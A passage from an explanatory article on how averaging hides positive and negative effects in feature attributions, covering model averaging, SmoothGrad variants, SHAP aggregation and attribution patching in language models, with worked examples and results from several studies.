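apart from sampling error. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55, and the error of −0.2 becomes −0.11.

This factor applies only if the models trained with and without the feature have the same squared bias, since averaging does not remove a bias that all members share. More generally, lowering two excess risks does not always lower the difference between them. If both are 0.3, they cancel and the estimated importance is correct. If averaging reduces them to 0.1 and 0.2, the estimate is off by 0.1. The theory gives a reason to expect an improvement, but experiments are needed to measure how often it occurs.

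Paillard and colleagues tested both approaches on three simulated datasets with 20 features each. They trained neural networks on 512 examples, estimated the true importances from 100,000 examples, and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. Explaining the averaged model gave LOCO scores with smaller errors on all three datasets and separated relevant from irrelevant features better. It also improved SAGE, which divides the model's reduction in loss among the features with Shapley values.

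The advantage nearly disappeared for permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature's values raises the loss. This measure applies the same model to the original and shuffled data, so the excess risks largely offset each other. The averaged models predicted substantially better than their members, but their permutation importances were barely more accurate, so the recommendation depends on the measure.

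Paillard and colleagues also tested real gene measurements from breast cancer patients, where they partly knew which genes should matter. They included ten genes that earlier research had linked to cancer subtypes and 40 whose values they had shuffled between patients. Explaining the averaged model ranked more of the ten known genes near the top than averaging the importances did.

In their largest study, Paillard and colleagues predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a British health database. They selected 50 of 2,922 proteins and trained ten models based on decision trees. The averaged model explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for the individual models. Explaining the averaged model and averaging the individual models' importances both identified well-known markers such as leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite.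 The proteins IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2 ranked among the important ones only when the researchers explained the averaged model. When they averaged the importances instead, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped zero.

Earlier research connects both proteins to insulin and body fat, which makes the result plausible, but the true importances are unknown. The ten models also had very different settings, with learning rates from 0.01 to 1, so some were probably much weaker than others. Part of the gain may come from reducing the harmful effect of poor models, which would not belong in a strict Rashomon set.

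The near-zero scores for these proteins also differ in kind from the loan officer's zero. LOCO measures how much a feature helps prediction, regardless of whether the feature raises or lowers the output. An estimated LOCO score can be negative if the model happens to predict better without the feature, and averaging can then cancel positive and negative estimates. But a negative score reflects estimation error and does not mean that the feature has the opposite effect in that model.

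If the models are averaged before attributions are computed, opposite effects cancel in the predictions instead of in the attributions. In the example of the duplicated income columns, suppose income has a variance of 1 and the correct output is twice the income, so both of the bank's networks predict perfectly. Shuffling a column with coefficient $c$ then raises the expected squared error by $2c^2$.

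| | Permutation importance of $x_1$ | Permutation importance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1: $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | 2 |
| Model 2: $-x_1 + 3x_2$ | 2 | 18 |
| Mean of the two importances | 2 | 10 |
| Averaged model: $2x_2$ | 0 | 8 |

Averaging the importances gives $x_1$ a score of 2, because squaring removes the signs. Averaging the models gives it a score of 0, because its coefficients of 1 and −1 cancel before the importance is computed. LOCO gives both columns 0 under either approach, because a model trained without one column can use the other. Exact duplicates violate an assumption in Paillard and colleagues' theory of permutation importance, but the calculation shows what their recommendation does to opposite effects.

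Cancellation in the predictions is often useful to a researcher who wants to learn about the data. Averaging the predictions of Laberge and colleagues' five networks reduced the response to the irrelevant feature $x_4$ and gave an error of 0.42, lower than that of any single network. But if the loan officer's bank uses model 1 in one branch and model 2 in another, the averaged model's importance of 0 for $x_1$ is wrong in both branches.

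## Averages inside a single explanation

A bank that uses one model and one explanation method can still report a zero for a feature whose positive and negative effects cancelled, because many methods compute an attribution by averaging. They may average over noisy copies of the input, the channels of a network, the people in a dataset or the orders in which features become known. The loan officer sees only the final attribution, so she can't compute a net-to-gross ratio to check for cancellation.

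### Noisy copies of one input

Gradient heatmaps of images tend to look noisy. SmoothGrad, a method from 2017, adds random noise to the image several times, computes the gradient for each copy and takes the signed mean. Two variants use the same noisy copies but merge them differently. If $g_k$ is the gradient for one pixel on copy $k$ of $J$, the three scores are

$$\text{SmoothGrad} = \frac1J\sum_{k} g_k, \qquad \text{SmoothGrad-Squared} = \frac1J\sum_{k} g_k^2, \qquad \text{VarGrad} = \operatorname{Var}(g_1, \dots, g_J).$$

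A zero from SmoothGrad can be correct in the same sense as a zero for an averaged model. With enough copies, SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a blurred model, whose output is the original model's mean output over the noise. For $|x|$ at $x = 0$, about half the copies have a slope of +1 and half have −1, so SmoothGrad gives roughly 0, and the blurred function is flat there. But any change in $x$ raises the original function, and SmoothGrad-Squared gives 1 at the same point.

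Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) compared the three rules in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They used each rule to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked share with the average colour, trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered images and measured its accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking, because it means the replaced pixels were informative.

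Without retraining, a network may fail on altered images simply because it has never seen any like them. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A retrained network still reached 63.5%, so most of the fall came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

The next table gives the accuracy in per cent on Food 101, a collection of food photographs, after the top 90% of pixels are removed. The base methods are the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network. Each average uses 15 noisy copies. A network trained on the unaltered photographs reaches 84.5%, and removing random pixels lowers accuracy to 68.4%.

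| Base method | Single attribution | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 78.4 | 83.1 | 8.3 | 15.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.9 | 82.9 | 27.8 | 25.2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 75.7 | 69.2 | 25.0 | 23.9 |

The signed mean is worse than random removal for all three base methods, and for two of them it is also worse than a single attribution. The two rules that prevent cancellation are far better. On Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, the gap is smaller but still wide. With the gradient as the base method, accuracy after removal is 65.0% for SmoothGrad, 12.4% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 9.2% for VarGrad.

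### Does removing the signs explain the gap?

Squaring stops opposite gradients from cancelling in the average. It also changes the final ranking, because a pixel with a large negative score moves from the bottom to the top. Hooker and colleagues tested the effect on ranking alone by squaring single attributions without averaging. This improved all three base methods, but only to slightly better than random. They concluded that dropping the sign did not explain the large gains and left the explanation to future work.

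A simple model explains much of the pattern. In this model, each pixel's gradient is normally distributed around zero across the noisy copies, with a larger standard deviation for pixels to which the network responds more strongly. For example, the gradients of two pixels might vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 1.

| How the pixels are ranked | Chance of ranking the stronger pixel first |
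|---|---|
| Signed score, single or averaged | 50% |
| Magnitude of one gradient | 70% |
| Magnitude of the mean of 15 gradients | 70% |
| Mean of 15 squared gradients | over 99% |

Averaging 15 signed gradients shrinks both pixels' scores by the same factor, $\sqrt{15}$, so it doesn't make the comparison more reliable. Averaging their squares estimates each pixel's typical magnitude more precisely as the number of gradients grows. On this account, the gain requires both squaring, which removes the signs and so keeps the magnitude, and averaging, which reduces the noise.

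Hooker and colleagues' observations fit this model. They noticed that for many images the mean gradient appeared much smaller than the mean squared gradient. They also noted that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad become the same rule when the mean gradient is zero, which would explain why they perform alike. The two methods' rankings must then be good mostly because they use the spread of the gradients, which the signed mean discards.

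The model also explains how a signed ranking can be worse than a random one. Pixels with strong responses collect at both ends of the ranking, so removing the top 90% still leaves those in the most negative 10%. Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping only the highest-ranked pixels. The next table compares the two ends of each ranking on Food 101, with the gradient as the base method.

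| Ranking | Accuracy with only the top 10% of pixels | Accuracy with only the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.1 | 68.4 |
| Single gradient | 78.8 | 78.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 73.1 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 74.2 | 15.7 |

For SmoothGrad, the two ends of the ranking are almost equally informative, and either one nearly restores the accuracy of the unaltered photographs. This is good evidence that the sign of a pixel's gradient is a poor indicator of its importance in these networks.

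In the first column, SmoothGrad-Squared's top 10% of pixels do ten points worse than SmoothGrad's, though they should have done better if the method had simply found the most informative pixels. A likely reason is how the pixels are arranged. Hooker and colleagues observed that the squared and variance rules tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels all over the image. Because neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other, a tenth of the pixels can preserve a rough picture of the whole dish if they are scattered, but only part of it if they are concentrated. Some of the advantage in the removal test therefore comes from removing compact regions. The simple model doesn't cover this effect or explain why SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient.

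Averaging with signs and then squaring the result would help to separate these effects, because it ranks by magnitude but still lets opposite signs cancel. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines "SmoothGrad Squared" this way, although it credits the rule to Hooker and colleagues. For gradients of 1 and −1, the mean of the squares is 1 and the square of the mean is 0, so anyone comparing published results for SmoothGrad-Squared has to check which formula produced them.

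### What later tests changed

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), which used SmoothGrad-Squared as a strong baseline, later raised doubts about the retraining test because the retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If the gaps form the outline of a pizza, the network may recognise the pizza from that outline alone.

Such leakage can only raise the retrained network's accuracy, so it can't explain the 8.3% for SmoothGrad-Squared. But it could have inflated the 83.1% for SmoothGrad, because the pattern of removed pixels depends on gradients for a particular class. The signed mean may therefore be less bad than the table suggests.

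*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced ROAD, a removal test designed to avoid this leakage. ROAD fills in each missing pixel with a noisy estimate instead of a fixed colour, so that the gaps are hard to detect. It can take 99% less time than the retraining test, and its results are more consistent between removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first.

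According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), ROAD scores still depend on processing applied to finished attributions without reference to the model. Squaring a single attribution is one such step. SmoothGrad-Squared is different because it squares before averaging, which keeps information that cannot be recovered from the SmoothGrad score. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) applied ROAD to eight attribution methods in four cases, drawn from two datasets and two networks, and found that the methods' rankings still differed from case to case.

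The experiment by Hooker and colleagues is still the clearest demonstration that averaging signed attributions can discard useful information inside one explanation. But it used one type of network, so its exact margins shouldn't guide the choice of a method for other models.

### Channels and components of a network

A convolutional network processes an image in many channels, each of which responds to a different pattern, so a heatmap for an inner layer has to combine them. Bertolini and colleagues explain a network's embedding, the list of numbers that summarises an image (512 for ResNet18 and 2,048 for Inception V3, another image network). For each number, they compute its gradient with respect to every channel of a chosen layer and merge the channels into one map. They then merge these maps.

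Either step can cancel out scores of opposite sign. Bertolini and colleagues call this "signal cancellation" and illustrate it with two sets of scores, {−1, 1, 0, 0} and {0, 0, 0, 0}, which both have a mean of zero.

Whether the cancellation matters depends on what the network does with the embedding. If a later task computes an output $\Theta$ from the components $\Psi_i$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \Theta}{\partial x} = \sum_i \frac{\partial \Theta}{\partial \Psi_i}\,\frac{\partial \Psi_i}{\partial x}.$$

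This signed sum is the exact gradient of the task's output, so any cancellation in it is real. Bertolini and colleagues therefore think the signed mean may be useful when there is such a task. Without a task, a plain average weights every component equally, so it explains the average of the numbers in the embedding, which usually has no meaning.

The signs of the components can even be arbitrary. Suppose two components both have a gradient of 0.3 for some pixel. An engineer could store the second component with the opposite sign and flip the sign of the next layer's weights on it. The network's output would be the same for every image, but the two gradients would be 0.3 and −0.3, and their mean would fall from 0.3 to 0. The mean magnitude would stay at 0.3. The variance, which Bertolini and colleagues propose as a remedy, would rise from 0 to 0.18, so it also depends on this arbitrary choice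 of sign.

To support their claim that the variance gives sparser maps, they prove that it is never larger than the mean magnitude if all scores lie between 0 and 1:

$$\operatorname{Var}(a) = \mathbb E[a^2] - \mathbb E[a]^2 \le \mathbb E[a] - \mathbb E[a]^2 \le \mathbb E[a].$$

The first inequality holds because squaring a number between 0 and 1 can't increase it. But scores in that range can't cancel, because none of them are negative, so the proof doesn't cover the case that motivated the rule. For scores of 10 and −10, the mean magnitude is 10 and the variance is at least 100.

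Bertolini and colleagues also found sparser maps on real images. They measured sparsity by rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 and averaging its values. Squaring alone lowers this average. Suppose the scores are half +1 and half −1 at one position, half +0.5 and half −0.5 at a second, and all 0 at a third. The mean magnitudes are 1, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.5. The variances, with a divisor of $n$, are 1, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.42. The variance map therefore counts as sparser, although both maps rank the positions identically. Comparing the mean magnitude with the standard deviation would have been fairer.

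Because of this sparsity, using the variance for both steps often left too little on the map. To find the features that dominate an embedding, Bertolini and colleagues therefore recommend the mean magnitude for one step and the variance for the other. To find features that the embedding has missed, they recommend the mean magnitude for both. This is sensible because, of these results, only a low mean magnitude rules out strong scores in every component.

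### Averaging SHAP values over a dataset

Analysts often average each feature's SHAP values over many people to find out which features matter most to a model overall. A signed mean is nearly useless for this. In the linear loan model, applicants with incomes of 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 have income attributions of −0.04, 0 and +0.04 relative to their average. The signed mean is 0, as it would be whatever weight the model gave income.

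The same is true of far more complicated models. In conditional SHAP, the expected output $v(S)$ for any set $S$ of known features equals the model's overall mean output when averaged over everyone in the data:

$$\mathbb E_x\bigl[v(S)\bigr] = \mathbb E_x\bigl[\mathbb E[F(X) \mid X_S = x_S]\bigr] = \mathbb E[F(X)].$$

A SHAP value is a weighted sum of differences between such expectations, so its average over the data is zero for every feature. Interventional SHAP has the same property if the features are independent. The zero average results only from comparing a population with itself. Signed means can still be informative for a subgroup. For example, the mean income attribution of rejected applicants shows whether income counted against them on balance.

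The usual solution is to average the absolute values, which gives income a score of 0.027 in the example. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists ten recent scientific studies that used this measure. One used it to pick the top 20 of 48 variables for predicting physiological age, and another to pick 4 of 32 for studying how wastewater plants remove pollutants. Taking absolute values stops one person's positive score from offsetting another's negative score, but it can't restore magnitude that had already cancelled within each person's score.

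### Cancellation within one SHAP value

The exclusive-or function shows how contributions can cancel within a single SHAP value. Its output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. At the input (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), the SHAP value of the first feature is the average of two contributions, because that feature can become known before or after the second.

| Order | Output before | Output after | Contribution of feature 1 |
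|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 first | $F(0,0) = 0$ | $F(1,0) = 1$ | +1 |
| Feature 1 second | $F(0,1) = 1$ | $F(1,1) = 0$ | −1 |

The average is 0, and by symmetry the second feature also gets 0. Completeness holds because the output is 0 at both the input and the baseline, so the attributions must sum to 0. Yet changing either feature alone changes the output from 0 to 1.

Integrated Gradients has the same problem. The smooth function $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ agrees with exclusive-or at all four corners. Its slope with respect to $x_1$ is $1 - 2x_2$, which falls from +1 at the baseline to −1 at the input. The average slope along the straight line between them is

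$$\int_0^1 (1 - 2\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.$$

The zero depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a population in which the two inputs are independent coin flips, the expected output is ½ when neither or only one input is known, and it falls to 0 once both are known to be 1. Each feature then contributes 0 if it comes first and −½ if it comes second, which average to a SHAP value of −¼. At the other three inputs, the SHAP values are +¼ or −¼, so the mean absolute SHAP value is ¼ for both features.

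### When every SHAP value for a feature is zero

A broad reference population and a large dataset don't solve the problem, though the exclusive-or example might suggest they do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a feature can have a SHAP value of exactly zero for every point in the data even though the model's output clearly depends on it. They study interventional SHAP, the version most people use, which fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones.

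In their main counterexample, Bhattacharjee and colleagues use data that form a ring in two dimensions. They searched for a model with a linear program, a standard optimisation method, which they could do because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs. They required the first feature's SHAP values to be zero on the data and maximised the difference between the outputs at two points that differ only in that feature.

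Readers can check a smaller case by hand. Suppose a model scores applicants by income (low = −1, average = 0, high = +1) and by whether they have a guarantor. The percentages are each group's share of applicants, and the scores are in arbitrary units.

| | Low income | Average income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantor | −1 (25%) | 0 (none) | +1 (25%) |
| Guarantor | +3 (none) | 0 (50%) | −3 (none) |

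Take an applicant with a high income and no guarantor. The mean score over all applicants is 0. If only her income is known, SHAP fills in a guarantor half the time, so her expected score is $\tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(-3) = -1$. If only her lack of a guarantor is known, it is 0, and if both facts are known, it is 1. Income contributes −1 when it comes first and +1 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is

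$$\tfrac12(-1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0) = 0.$$

The same calculation gives 0 for the other two groups of applicants, so the mean absolute SHAP value of income is 0. An analyst might therefore drop income, even though it is the only thing that separates the applicants who score −1 from those who score +1.

The cause is the −3 and +3 in the bottom row. No applicant has these combinations, so the bank would never see these scores, but SHAP uses them to calculate its expectations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that earlier researchers exploited the same weakness to make an unfair model look fair.

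The proposed fix is to explain the missing combinations as well. The analyst shuffles each column of the data independently, which keeps each feature's distribution but breaks the links between features. She then computes SHAP values for the shuffled rows, using the shuffled data as the reference, and averages their absolute values. In the example, an eighth of the shuffled rows have a high income and a guarantor, with an income SHAP value of −2, and another eighth have a low income and a guarantor, with a value of +2. The mean absolute SHAP value for income rises from 0 to 0.5.

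Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's SHAP values are zero on every such combination exactly when the model ignores the feature on all of them. They write the SHAP value as $A_iF - B_iF$, where $A_i$ averages the expected outputs over sets that include feature $i$ and $B_i$ averages them over sets that don't. If the difference is zero everywhere, $A_iF$ equals $B_iF$, which can't depend on feature $i$. They show that $A_i$ is invertible and turns functions that ignore the feature into functions that also ignore it, so $F$ must ignore the feature. The argument needs the SHAP values to be zero on all combinations, so zeros on real data points alone aren't enough.

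The guarantee is weaker for scores that are small but not zero. If a model with $d$ features has outputs between 0 and 1 and a feature's mean absolute SHAP value on shuffled data is at most $\epsilon$, some function that ignores that feature approximates the model with a mean squared error below $d^2\epsilon$. To guarantee a typical error below 0.1, $\epsilon$ must be at most 0.0001 with 10 features and 0.000004 with 50. A similar result, with an additional error term, holds for KernelSHAP regardless of how well it approximates the exact SHAP values.

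The guarantee also applies to the shuffled data, so the error could be larger for real applicants if their combinations of features are rare after shuffling. The repair can also keep a feature that affects only combinations no applicant has. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that analysts who already use SHAP to remove features should shuffle the columns first, but they don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for this purpose.

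### Paths through a language model

Cancellation can also hide which components of a language model produce a given behaviour. Kramár and colleagues measure a component's effect by replacing its activation on one prompt with its activation on another. Doing this for every component often takes too much computation. In the language model Chinchilla 70B, a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations, and each replacement requires another run of the model.

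Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the measured behaviour:

$$\hat I(n) = \bigl(n(x^{\text{noise}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\bigr)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial n},$$

where $n(x)$ is the component's activation on prompt $x$ and $\mathcal L$ measures the behaviour. This takes two forward runs and one backward run of the model for each pair of prompts. Researchers can then test the components with the largest estimates by actually replacing their activations.

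The estimate can miss a component whose direct effect on the output and indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is $1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true value. Because the two effects mostly cancel, a modest error in one causes a large relative error in the total, and the component may rank too low for anyone to test it.

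Kramár and colleagues call their remedy GradDrop. For each of the model's $L$ layers in turn, they block the gradient through that layer and recompute all the estimates. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect leaves the direct effect exposed. They then combine the absolute values of the estimates $\hat I_\ell$:

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bigl|\hat I_\ell(n)\bigr|.$$

Suppose the model in the example has 11 layers and the indirect effect passes through only one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other nine gives 0.01. The combined estimate is $1.09/10 = 0.109$. It is close to the true 0.10 only by coincidence, but the component's estimated effect is now about ten times larger, so the component is more likely to be tested. This method requires one extra backward run per layer, or about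 half as many if the researchers reuse intermediate results.

To check that cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect, a ratio that would be 10 in the example. They did this for the three worst misses among the neurons that GradDrop had corrected in Pythia-12B, an open language model, on a prompt about Barcelona and Spain. Two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, while the median among neurons with a direct effect was 0.77. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. For the attention components on the same prompt, most of the improvement came from a separate correction for places where the gradient is nearly flat.

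GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many pairs of prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the pair. A component missed on one pair may stand out on another, if the average uses absolute values. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend GradDrop mainly for single pairs.

They average absolute values only to select candidates, and define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its signed mean effect over the prompts. A component with an effect of +0.5 on half the pairs and −0.5 on the other half would get an estimate of 0.5, but the final test would give it a contribution of 0 and reject it. This is consistent if the goal is to find components that push the behaviour in one direction overall. A researcher who wants every component that affects the behaviour would have to average absolute values in the final test too.

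Researchers who trace circuits, the networks of components behind a behaviour, can avoid part of the problem by scoring the connections between components instead of the components themselves. Kramár and colleagues note that attribution patching extends easily to these connections. In the example, the direct connection to the output would score 1.00 and the connection to the later layer about −0.99, so both would rank near the top even though their sum is close to zero.
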